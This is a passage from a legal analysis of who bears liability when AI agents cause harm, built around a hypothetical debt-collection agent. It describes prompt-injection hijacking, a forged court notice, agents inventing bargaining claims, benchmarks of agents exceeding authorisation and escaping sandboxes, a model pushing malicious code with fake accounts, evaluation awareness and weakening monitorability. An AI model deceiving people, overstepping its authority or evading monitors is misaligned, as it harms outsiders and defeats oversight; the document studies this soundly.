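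| Wrong J. Lee (variant 1) | Make the agent ask for two matching identifiers | Supply dates of birth and check them | Enter a customer number instead of a name |
| Forged notice (variant 3) | Train and test the agent not to forge documents | Screen outgoing messages | Almost nothing |
| Hijacked agent | Train the agent not to take orders from outsiders | Keep the agent that reads incoming mail away from payments | Almost nothing |

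In variant 1, the deployer is usually the cheapest avoider. The developer has never seen the customer file, so it can't know that the firm has two customers called J. Lee or which of them owes money. A clerk who typed only a name when the customer number was on the screen could have prevented the mix-up in seconds, but the clerk works for the firm, so the firm should pay for that mistake too. The developer should share the loss if its agent had the right date of birth and ignored it.

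Variant 3 favors placing liability on the developer, mainly because many deployers use the same agent. If 500 firms each spent $20,000 on a filter for forged court papers, they would spend $10 million in total. If the developer could train and test the forgery out of the agent for $1 million, the cost would be $2,000 per firm. The comparison would change for a firm that had already seen its agent forge a notice, since it could prevent the next forgery by switching the agent off.

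These answers depend on costs that courts would have to estimate after the accident, and the best-placed party may be bankrupt or abroad. It would be safer to let the victim sue either the developer or the deployer for the whole loss and let those two divide it afterwards. The European directive does this when more than one manufacturer is liable for the same damage.

Contracts could undo the division. A developer with more bargaining power may make a small deployer accept all the losses, including those from forgeries the deployer couldn't realistically prevent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive forbids contract terms that reduce an injured person's claim, but it gives no claim to clients who have lost only money.

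### When an outsider hijacks the agent

AI agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, and they sometimes mistake text in them for instructions. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions, which is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could reply to one of the firm's letters and hide instructions in the reply for the agent to make every customer pay into a new account.

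The fraudster intended the harm and should be liable for all of it. But the customers may never find the fraudster, so it matters whether the firm or the developer has to pay instead. The older forms of strict liability often excuse a defendant when a stranger deliberately caused the harm. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone deliberately blocked a washbasin in a Melbourne building and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's goods on a lower floor. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act.

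The European Parliament and Council of the European Union took the opposite approach for defective products. If a product has a security weakness that makes it less safe than people are entitled to expect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if an outsider exploited the weakness. This is the better rule for AI agents, because strangers will predictably try to give them orders, and victims cannot make an agent more resistant. The directive would still not cover the customers in this example, who lost only money.

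Whether the developer or the deployer could take the cheapest precaution depends on what the agent was able to do. Developers can make agents harder to fool, but deployers can often limit the damage at little cost by not letting one agent both read strangers' messages and change payment details. The deploying firm should therefore bear most of the loss if it gave the agent both powers unnecessarily. If J. Lee planted the instructions, J. Lee should receive no compensation.

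### Innovation, insurance and small firms

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that more regulation is the last thing it needs. Van Sparrentak replies that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Stanciuc quotes both. Van Sparrentak has the stronger argument, because the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies reduce risks and does not itself provide compensation for the people they harm.

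Kokalari's objection has a stronger economic version. A strictly liable firm pays for all the harm its agent does but doesn't receive all the benefits. In the example of the letters, the agent saved the firm $4,000 and cost strangers $6,000. If it also saved debtors $5,000 by arranging payment plans faster, using it would be worthwhile overall, but the firm would stop using it. This is a drawback of strict liability, but if society wants the debtors to have that benefit, a subsidy would be fairer than leaving four strangers to pay for it.

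Haykel discusses two alternatives that could also protect innovation. The first gives companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a weaker version, a presumption against liability for certified AI systems. The second pays victims from a no-fault compensation scheme. Immunity alone would make the namesake bear the loss because the developer had passed an audit, so it is hard to defend without a compensation scheme.

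Insurers have reason to be nervous about AI agents because they normally rely on accidents being fairly independent, and one bad update could make the same agent malfunction at thousands of firms on the same day. The European directive makes the risk harder to insure by forbidding countries to cap a company's liability. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a December press release for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover, though brokers have an interest in such warnings. But without strict liability the same losses would still occur, and uninsured strangers would bear more of them. If no insurer will cover an agent at a price the deployer can afford, the deployer has good reason to limit what the agent can do.

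Small businesses have the most to fear, because a single claim could ruin one. Januschewsky, who runs a small Austrian business and is about to test an app with outside users, thinks the new product rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. But a victim's loss is just as large when a small firm causes it. As a compromise, the directive lets small companies whose software goes into a larger manufacturer's product agree with the manufacturer that it won't seek reimbursement from them, and the victim can still claim in full. Developers could give small deployers similar protection from claims over forged notices, while leaving each deployer to pay for mix-ups it could have prevented by using a date of birth.

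## The fifth view: judge the agent's own conduct or purpose

Strict liability can compensate a victim even when nobody intended the harm, but some laws require intent. For AI agents, the most important of these is probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Act covers intentional access without authorisation, and also a person who knowingly transmits a program and so "intentionally causes damage". There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face, and Mukherjee and Chang think software cannot have the mental state the statute requires. Companies can also sue under the Act, as Amazon did over Perplexity's shopping assistant, so the lack of intent affects compensation as well as punishment.

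Supporters of the fifth view try to close this gap by judging what the agent did. They disagree about whether courts should look for a purpose in the agent's behaviour or judge its conduct without reference to purpose.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, people might avoid liability by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold agents to objective standards, which in practice means holding the people who design, deploy and use the agents to those standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, given what it knew. The court could also ignore intention and either require reasonable care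 or impose strict liability.

One of their examples is defamation. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists so that fear of being sued doesn't discourage people from discussing public issues. A language model has no freedom to protect and can't be discouraged by fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply the rule to its output. They would treat a false statement by a model like a defective product and expect the companies behind it to take precautions such as filtering. This is a good argument about the model, but the threat of a lawsuit could still silence a person who publishes criticism with an agent's help.

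The argument is weaker for hacking offences, where the intent requirement protects people from conviction for accidents. Presuming intent from foreseeability would remove most of the difference between intent and negligence. *DPP v Smith* (1961) set a similar test in English law, treating the natural consequences of an act as intended. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the law soon abandoned this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

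The result also depends on whose conduct the court judges. No reasonable debt collector would forge a court notice, so in variant 3 the firm would be liable if the court judged the agent as it would judge a human collector. If the court asked only whether the firm had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, a careful firm would not be liable. Ayres and Balkin seem to prefer the second test, at least in copyright, where they would give an AI company a defence if it had done enough to prevent infringement, even if a particular output still infringed. On that reading, their proposal gives J. Lee little that negligence law doesn't already offer.

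### Reading purpose from behaviour

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the agent has a mind. They point out that courts already infer human intent from behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed that he had signed a contract to sell his farm as a joke. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Gervais and Nay separate the question of whether an agent is a legal person, which they think it should not be, from the question of whether the law may attribute intent to what it does. They propose five factors for deciding the latter:

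- *Autonomy*: how far the agent's actions went beyond what a human had specified.
- *Persistence*: whether the agent kept pursuing its goal and adapted to obstacles.
- *Reliance*: whether its designers built it to win people's trust.
- *Opacity*: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- *Context*: whether it worked in a risky field, such as finance, or with vulnerable people.

The forged notice fits several of these. The agent was told to recover $4,000, with no mention of court papers, and it was working in finance. If it forged the notice only after two polite letters had failed, it was also adapting to an obstacle.

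Gervais and Nay tested persistence by telling an agent to build a web server and then sabotaging the work with missing software, blocked files and other faults. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They also ran 100 simulated negotiations in which one agent bought a software licence from another. All ended in a deal, and the agents invented budget limits and costs as bargaining tactics, although nobody had told them to lie. This is fairly close to the forged notice, since the agents used deception to reach a lawful goal. The evidence is limited, partly because an AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human guidance. The 50 programming trials also don't rule out the sort of replaced goal that may explain the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

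Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose. An agent is not more purposeful because nobody can explain its behaviour or because its users are children. Those facts are better reasons for making a claim easier to prove, and Gervais and Nay partly use them that way. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose criteria closer to the ordinary idea of intent: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They also stress that these properties result from how people designed the agent, which is a reason to look at the developer as well as the deployer.

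The five factors are still only a proposal. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), who practise at the law firm Jones Walker, describe them as useful for organising evidence but not part of a recognised legal test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court allowed several claims to proceed without adopting any general theory of artificial intent.

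Mukherjee and Chang use an agent's behaviour mainly as evidence about the people behind it. In their scheme, the agent's goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety design for care. A court would look for the goals in technical records such as the reward function, which defines what a system scores points for during training. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. A goal such as maximising user engagement at all costs would suggest recklessness or negligence instead. The goal "Recover $4,000" is closer to the engagement example. It shows that the firm wanted its money and was perhaps careless about the method, so a court using this approach would probably not find that the firm intended forgery.

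They treat foresight too broadly when they argue that a developer can't plead ignorance of a risk described in its system's training data. A language model's training data covers almost every crime people have written about, so almost every crime would count as foreseen. The agent's logs are better evidence. If they recorded a prediction that a fake court notice would make J. Lee pay, the firm had a specific warning, provided somebody could have read it in time.

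### A formal test of intent

Persistence can show that an agent was pursuing something, but not which results were part of its plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a more exact test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome, either because the outcome was impossible or because it would have happened anyway.

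Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop the idea by imagining that the outcome is guaranteed. In their basic version, an agent that took action *a* intended outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been at least as good for it once *o* was guaranteed:

E[U | *a*] ≤ E[U | *a′*, with *o* guaranteed]

Here U measures how well the result serves the agent's goals, and E is the average over everything the agent treats as possible.

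Suppose the agent in variant 3 behaves as if recovering the money earned 100 points and forging the notice lost 5. It also predicts that J. Lee will pay only if they believe a court is involved. Forging the notice then scores 95, and doing nothing scores 0.

- If payment were guaranteed, doing nothing would score 100. This is more than 95, so the agent intended the payment.
- If J. Lee's false belief were guaranteed, J. Lee would pay and doing nothing would again score 100. The agent therefore intended the deception.
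- If J. Lee's sleepless night were guaranteed, but nothing else, doing nothing would still score 0. The agent did not intend the sleepless night.

The deception was a means of getting paid, and lawyers also treat necessary means as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. He had still intended to corrupt a public official. Likewise, the deception would still be intended even though J. Lee really owed $4,000.

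The basic test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. In an example from Halpern, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis cares only about killing Rufus, he intends only that death, because he would plant the bomb whether or not it affected Sibella. But if he wants both of them dead, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb if one death were guaranteed, so the basic test implies that he intended neither. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove the agent's reason to act.

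Ward and colleagues also correct for luck, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition could count an outcome as intended even if the agent had no influence over it. If J. Lee had already posted a cheque when the notice arrived, the notice made no difference to that payment, so the agent did not intentionally cause it.

In cases of mistaken identity, intent depends on what the agent believed. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he thought the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people. In variant 1, the agent makes the reverse mistake and treats two people called J. Lee as one. The table applies the test to this case and the others.

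| Outcome | Would guaranteeing it remove the reason to act? | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer hears about the debt (variant 1) | Yes | Yes, as a means of getting paid |
| The namesake loses a job (variant 1) | No | No |
| J. Lee believes the forged notice (variant 3) | Yes | Yes, as a means of getting paid |
| J. Lee loses sleep (variant 3) | Not unless fear is what makes J. Lee pay | Only if fear is part of the plan |
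| The person the agent found is ruined (variant 4) | Yes | Yes, although it was the wrong J. Lee |

The row about lost sleep shows that the test's result can depend on how an expert models the events. The expert could treat J. Lee's fear as a link in the chain that leads to payment or as a by-product of the false belief, and the result would differ. Halpern acknowledges this weakness in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. Whether the person who diverted it intended the man's death depends on whether the model treats hitting him and killing him as separate events. A court would have to choose how to describe the events, much as it does when it decides whether harm was foreseeable.

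### Harm the agent expected but did not need

The formal test leaves out harm that an agent expects and accepts. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a plane owner who puts a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The owner does not want the passengers to die but knows that they will. An English jury may find intent to kill if death was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. Lawyers call this oblique intent, which is close to knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*.

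Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it assigns that effect a probability above some threshold, either overall or assuming its plan succeeds. The assumption of success matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if the owner collects the insurance.

With a threshold of 95%, the agent in variant 3 would obliquely intend J. Lee's sleepless night if it had predicted that result with 98% confidence. The threshold would help the namesake in variant 1 less, because an agent that is sure it has the right person assigns almost no probability to harming somebody who owes nothing. If the agent put the chance of a mix-up at 40% and sent the message anyway, its conduct would look reckless, but 40% is still well below the threshold.

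*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* predicts that algorithms will commit crimes more often as side effects than as aims, so oblique intent could matter a lot. But the paper notes that some learning systems choose actions without predicting the results. Developers might therefore have a bad incentive to build agents that look ahead less, in order to reduce their own liability.

### Finding out what the agent was pursuing

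Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacking Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. If they had already known, most would have had no reason to break in, so under the formal test they intended breaking in as a means of finding out. Most did not need to damage anything, so only those that sabotaged other agents' transfers of private data intended any damage.

This analysis relies heavily on the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not have been their real ones. The agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiations invented budget limits to influence the other side. An agent may be more candid in its private reasoning, but a court can't assume so.

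Ward and colleagues check whether an agent intended an outcome by securing that outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this test to a game-playing agent that had trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so it had not been pursuing the coin. Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. Once the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. They treat the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

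An expert witness could rerun the collection agent on J. Lee's file with a note that the debt had been paid and count how often it still forged a notice. The witness could then repeat the test with a note that a real court case was under way. If the agent stopped forging notices in those runs too, that would suggest it had used the original notice to make J. Lee believe there was a court case.

But changing the situation can also change how the agent understands it. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a note about a real court case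 might make the collection agent more cautious about forging court papers, whatever its original purpose.

### How transferred intent could return

In variant 3, transferred intent failed because it moves intent from one victim to another, not from one actor to another. If the law attributed the agent's purpose to its deployer, it would remove that obstacle. Suppose the forged notice reaches a stranger, J. Lee, who panics and pays $4,000. Attribution would give the firm the agent's intent to deceive the debtor, and the ordinary rule would then extend that intent to Lee. The law would treat the firm as having deliberately deceived Lee, even though neither the firm nor the agent had Lee in mind.

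Even so, a court may be able to combine the two steps in only a few cases. In civil law, transferred intent mostly covers physical attacks and confinement, which a collection agent is unlikely to commit. Criminal law is more flexible about the type of offence, but Gervais and Nay oppose attributing a guilty mind to an AI system in criminal cases. The combination would also change little in the ordinary mix-ups. In variant 2, the agent meant only to contact a debtor, so it had no unlawful intent to transfer. In variant 1, it had one only if the law forbade the firm to tell a debtor's employer about the debt.

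Gervais and Nay cite transferred intent as an example of courts treating people as having intended results they did not aim for. It is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the firm in variant 3 never meant to deceive anyone. Latimer meant to hit someone with his belt, and the court only had to decide whether it mattered whom he hit.

### Corporate intent and the risk of a shield

Companies are a closer precedent because courts convict them even though they have no minds. The US Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), attributing an employee's intent to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang rely on this case, though they acknowledge that convicting a company usually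 requires a guilty human whose intent can be attributed to it. Combining employees' knowledge weakens that requirement, but all the knowledge still comes from people. If only the agent aimed to forge a notice, there is no human intent to attribute.

In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would look instead at whether people recklessly deployed the agent or deliberately avoided learning the truth, for example by refusing to test how the agent behaves under pressure. This limit is sensible, but it leaves part of the original gap open, because recklessness is not enough for an offence that requires intentional access.

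Desai and Riedl share a common worry that humans would use the agent to avoid responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang report the same objection to making AI systems legal persons, since nobody could jail an "electronic person" and it might own nothing. The European Parliament recommended exploring this status in 2017, but the EU's advisory bodies rejected the idea, and Idaho and Utah have since ruled out AI personhood by statute.

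Gervais and Nay reply that attributing intent is different from granting personhood. A court can attribute intent for one legal purpose at a time without giving the agent rights, and a human or a company remains responsible. This answers the worry about who pays, but it is less convincing about blame inside a firm. A manager who half expected the forgery could point to a finding that the agent had formed the purpose by itself. Courts could prevent this by using the agent's purpose only to add to human liability.

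Attribution could also be unfair to a careful deployer. Gervais and Nay note that intentional wrongs justify wider liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. A firm that had forbidden forgery and tested for it could face all three because of one notice it knew nothing about.

A court could avoid this by using the agent's purpose more narrowly. The third view requires the court to imagine a human clerk in the agent's place. The court could use the formal test to decide what that clerk would have intended, then order the firm, as the clerk's employer, to compensate J. Lee. It would not have to pretend that the firm meant to deceive anyone, and J. Lee would need separate evidence about the people at the firm to win punitive damages.

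## How predictable wrong-target and wrong-means harm is

A court that imagines a human clerk in the agent's place can compensate J. Lee even if nobody expected the forgery. But negligence, employer liability and even many forms of strict liability depend at least partly on what people could have expected. Researchers have run agents through thousands of tasks and counted how often the agents did things nobody asked for.

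### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count. It collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and builds 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user who wants help with a software error lets the agent read an online forum but has not authorised it to post there in the user's name.

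Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

Agents that completed the task overstepped in 19.1% of runs, almost exactly the overall rate, so a manager who checks only whether the task was completed would learn very little about whether the agent overstepped. More reasoning didn't change the rate overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a deployer can't assume that the problem comes mainly from hackers.

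The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. This is only a correlation, though it held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework and type of work. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that models ask less often when acting than they judge they should. An agent might correctly answer that it should check which of two customers named J. Lee is meant, and still pick one without checking.

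The wording of the task strongly affects how often an agent oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave programming agents harmless tasks and checked for actions the user had not authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. The published statistics imply about 13 cases out of 76, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. The full benchmark had 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). In that benchmark, agents took far fewer unrequested actions in a framework that asks before continuing than in more permissive ones.

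A firm that types only "recover $4,000" has left out the sentence that changed the agent's behavior. The result should also worry a firm that included the sentence, because the agent may have reacted to it without understanding why the limits were there. The agent might then respect every listed limit but miss an obvious one that nobody wrote down.

Test results are mixed. *DelegationBench* describes another benchmark, AgentBoundary, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused permitted ones that looked risky.

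### Harm to people outside the task

Most tests take place in closed simulations, where there are no real outsiders to harm. One exception was an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be about 11% to 35%. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

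Anthropic has since built a larger test called Siren, with more than 1,700 scenarios. It gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside them (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed to in 25.8% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

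The models improved a lot, but mostly in what they do after finding a way out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models still reached outside it, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. These attempts fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission.

These tests mainly concern wrong means. The evidence on wrong targets is limited to isolated examples, such as one in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down all users' similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. None of these studies measured how often an agent picks the wrong person from a list of customers, so a debt-collection firm would have to measure that rate itself.

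### From the test to the customer file

Anthropic has also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. That is about one in 120 million, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 at AISI. The two figures are compatible because very few of the 481 million transcripts combined a hacking task with a way onto the internet. A deployer needs the rate for agents doing its own kind of work with its own tools, and neither figure is a good estimate of that rate.

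The 19.2% figure in the study by Zhang and colleagues has a similar problem. It could be too high for ordinary work, since every task was based on a case where an agent had already misbehaved, and the testers left the forbidden route open. It could also be too low, because the study counted only the unauthorised actions its designers had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, whereas a collection agent might pursue one debtor for weeks. AISI treats its own measurements of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

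Data from actual use are scarcer. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which occurred while the model was working to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a separate goal. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent produces many, so even a rate this low can add up. If the collection agent needed ten completions for each of 20,000 accounts, it would produce 200,000, and a rate just under 0.01% would allow nearly 20 incidents.

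Models may also behave differently because they notice they are being tested. In one study, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suspecting a test needn't change what a model does, but Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of testing to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes the audit figures from Anthropic's own report and objects that the report barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

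*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed the evaluation. If models behave better when they suspect a test, some of the fall from 25.8% to about 1% may not carry over to real customers.

The effect can also run the other way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation. A model might be more careful with people it believed were real, but Mythos 5's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar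 results in other companies' models. This is a warning for deployers, because an agent that can persuade itself that a real software maintainer is imaginary could presumably do the same with J. Lee.

Deployers may also get less warning in future. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. When researchers told models to break out of a weak simulated sandbox, a monitor missed recent models' attempts more often than earlier models'. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 refused to try in most runs. The tests used pre-release models acting on instructions, so they don't show how often unnoticed attempts happen in ordinary use. But they make a month without alerts weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

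### Forty victims nobody can name

Suppose that the firm has measured its agent and found the error rate used earlier, 0.2% over 20,000 accounts. It expects 40 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that there will be none is

0.998^20,000 ≈ e^−40 ≈ 4 × 10^−18

or about four in a billion billion. The firm can even be about 95% sure that the number will fall between 28 and 52. Yet the chance of a mistake on any one account is only one in 500, and nobody at the firm could name a single victim in advance.

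Whether such knowledge amounts to intent depends on the substantial-certainty test. The standard case is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair and a woman fell as she tried to sit down. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the boy had committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The firm is far more certain that somebody will get hurt than the boy could have been. If certainty alone established intent, the firm would have intended harm to about 40 strangers.

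The Restatement comment that confines the test to a particular victim or a small local group avoids this result. It also explains that the test becomes less convincing as the victims become harder to identify, the period gets longer and the causal chain gets more complicated. All three conditions apply to an agent that works through 20,000 accounts for a year and does its damage through other people's employers.

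A federal court in Maryland reasoned similarly in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1997). A truck driver who developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a smoker sued the cigarette maker for battery. The court accepted that the company may have known smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but held that this general knowledge was not an intent to touch any particular person.

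Courts have been more willing to find intent when the harm falls on a neighbourhood. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), the Supreme Court of Washington held that a smelting company had the intent needed for trespass when metal particles from its chimney settled on land about four miles away, because it knew the particles had to land somewhere. But a smelter's particles settle on most of the land nearby, while the agent would mishandle only 40 of the 20,000 accounts.

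Kenneth Simons gives a qualified defence of the distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder may correctly predict that a large project will injure several workers despite reasonable precautions, and we don't normally think the builder is wrong to go ahead. We think very differently of someone who knows that their next act will injure a particular worker. Treating the two alike is a problem partly because almost any worthwhile activity becomes certain to hurt somebody if people do enough of it.

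In the collection agent example, a large firm that pays for the second identity check expects only four mistakes, but it is still 98% sure to make at least one. A small firm that skips the check and runs the same agent on 500 accounts has only a 63% chance of harming anyone. If certainty amounted to intent, the large careful firm would be closer to an intentional wrong than the small careless one, because the result would depend mostly on the size of the business.

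So the firm's statistics are poor evidence of intent but very good evidence of carelessness. A firm that has measured the error rate, knows that a check would cost 50 cents per account and decides not to buy it can hardly say that the harm was unforeseeable. It may even be reckless, since it consciously ran a risk with little reason to. Whether it was reckless depends on how weak its reasons were, whereas the calculation with e^−40 would give the same result for a firm with excellent reasons.

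A firm's knowledge can also move from statistical towards individual as it learns more. Mistakes about identity are not spread evenly over the 20,000 people. Suppose that all 40 occur among 100 accounts where the records contain two people with the same name and no date of birth. Each of those accounts then has a 40% chance of a mistake, and the firm could identify them with a simple search. The firm still isn't substantially certain of harm to any one person, and people who share a name don't live in one localised area, but the potential victims are now a small, identifiable group. If the agent reports two matches for J. Lee and a manager tells it to send the message to both, the manager has individual knowledge that one of them is the wrong person, even without knowing which.

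### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

People judge foreseeability after the harm has happened, and experiments show that knowing the outcome greatly affects their judgment. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group learned that a flood had occurred and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Instructions designed to counteract this hindsight bias had no significant effect on a third group.

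Experts show a related bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Doctors like these testify in negligence trials, and AI researchers might similarly testify about what a reasonable deployer would have done.

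Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described a case to 167 American magistrate judges, told each of them one of three outcomes of the appeal, and asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand. Across the three groups, the percentages of judges who chose the outcome they had been told added up to about 172%. The total would have been about 100% if being told the outcome had made no difference.

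None of these experiments involved AI agents, but the bias would probably hurt a deployer most in variant 3. Mix-ups over names are easy to predict, so knowing that one happened does little to make it seem more foreseeable. Far fewer people would have predicted a forged court notice, but a jury that has read one may find it hard to imagine not having thought of it.

An accident is still some evidence that the risk was real. If nobody measured how often the agent forges documents, one forgery suggests that the rate was not tiny. If the firm tested 50,000 messages and found no forgeries, one forgery should change the estimate much less. Dated evidence is the best protection against hindsight. California's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" came four months after the attack, so the alert that OpenAI's staff received on June 27 supports the claim better than anything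 written since. A court judging a firm that launched its agent in March 2026 should likewise disregard the study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared in October.

### What a deployer can foresee in late 2026

A firm launching a collection agent now has much more to go on, though the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

| Failure | Foreseeable to the firm? | Evidence that could change the answer |
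|---|---|---|
| Confusing two people who share a name | Yes, from ordinary experience with human clerks | A count showing that the agent almost never does it with the firm's records |
| Taking an extra step nobody authorised, such as contacting an employer | Yes | Field data showing that written limits almost eliminate it |
| Deceiving someone to get the task done | Probably | Tests of ordinary business agents that look specifically for deception |
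| Breaking into an outsider's computers | Yes for a company testing hacking agents, but hardly for a debt collector | Break-ins by agents doing routine office work |
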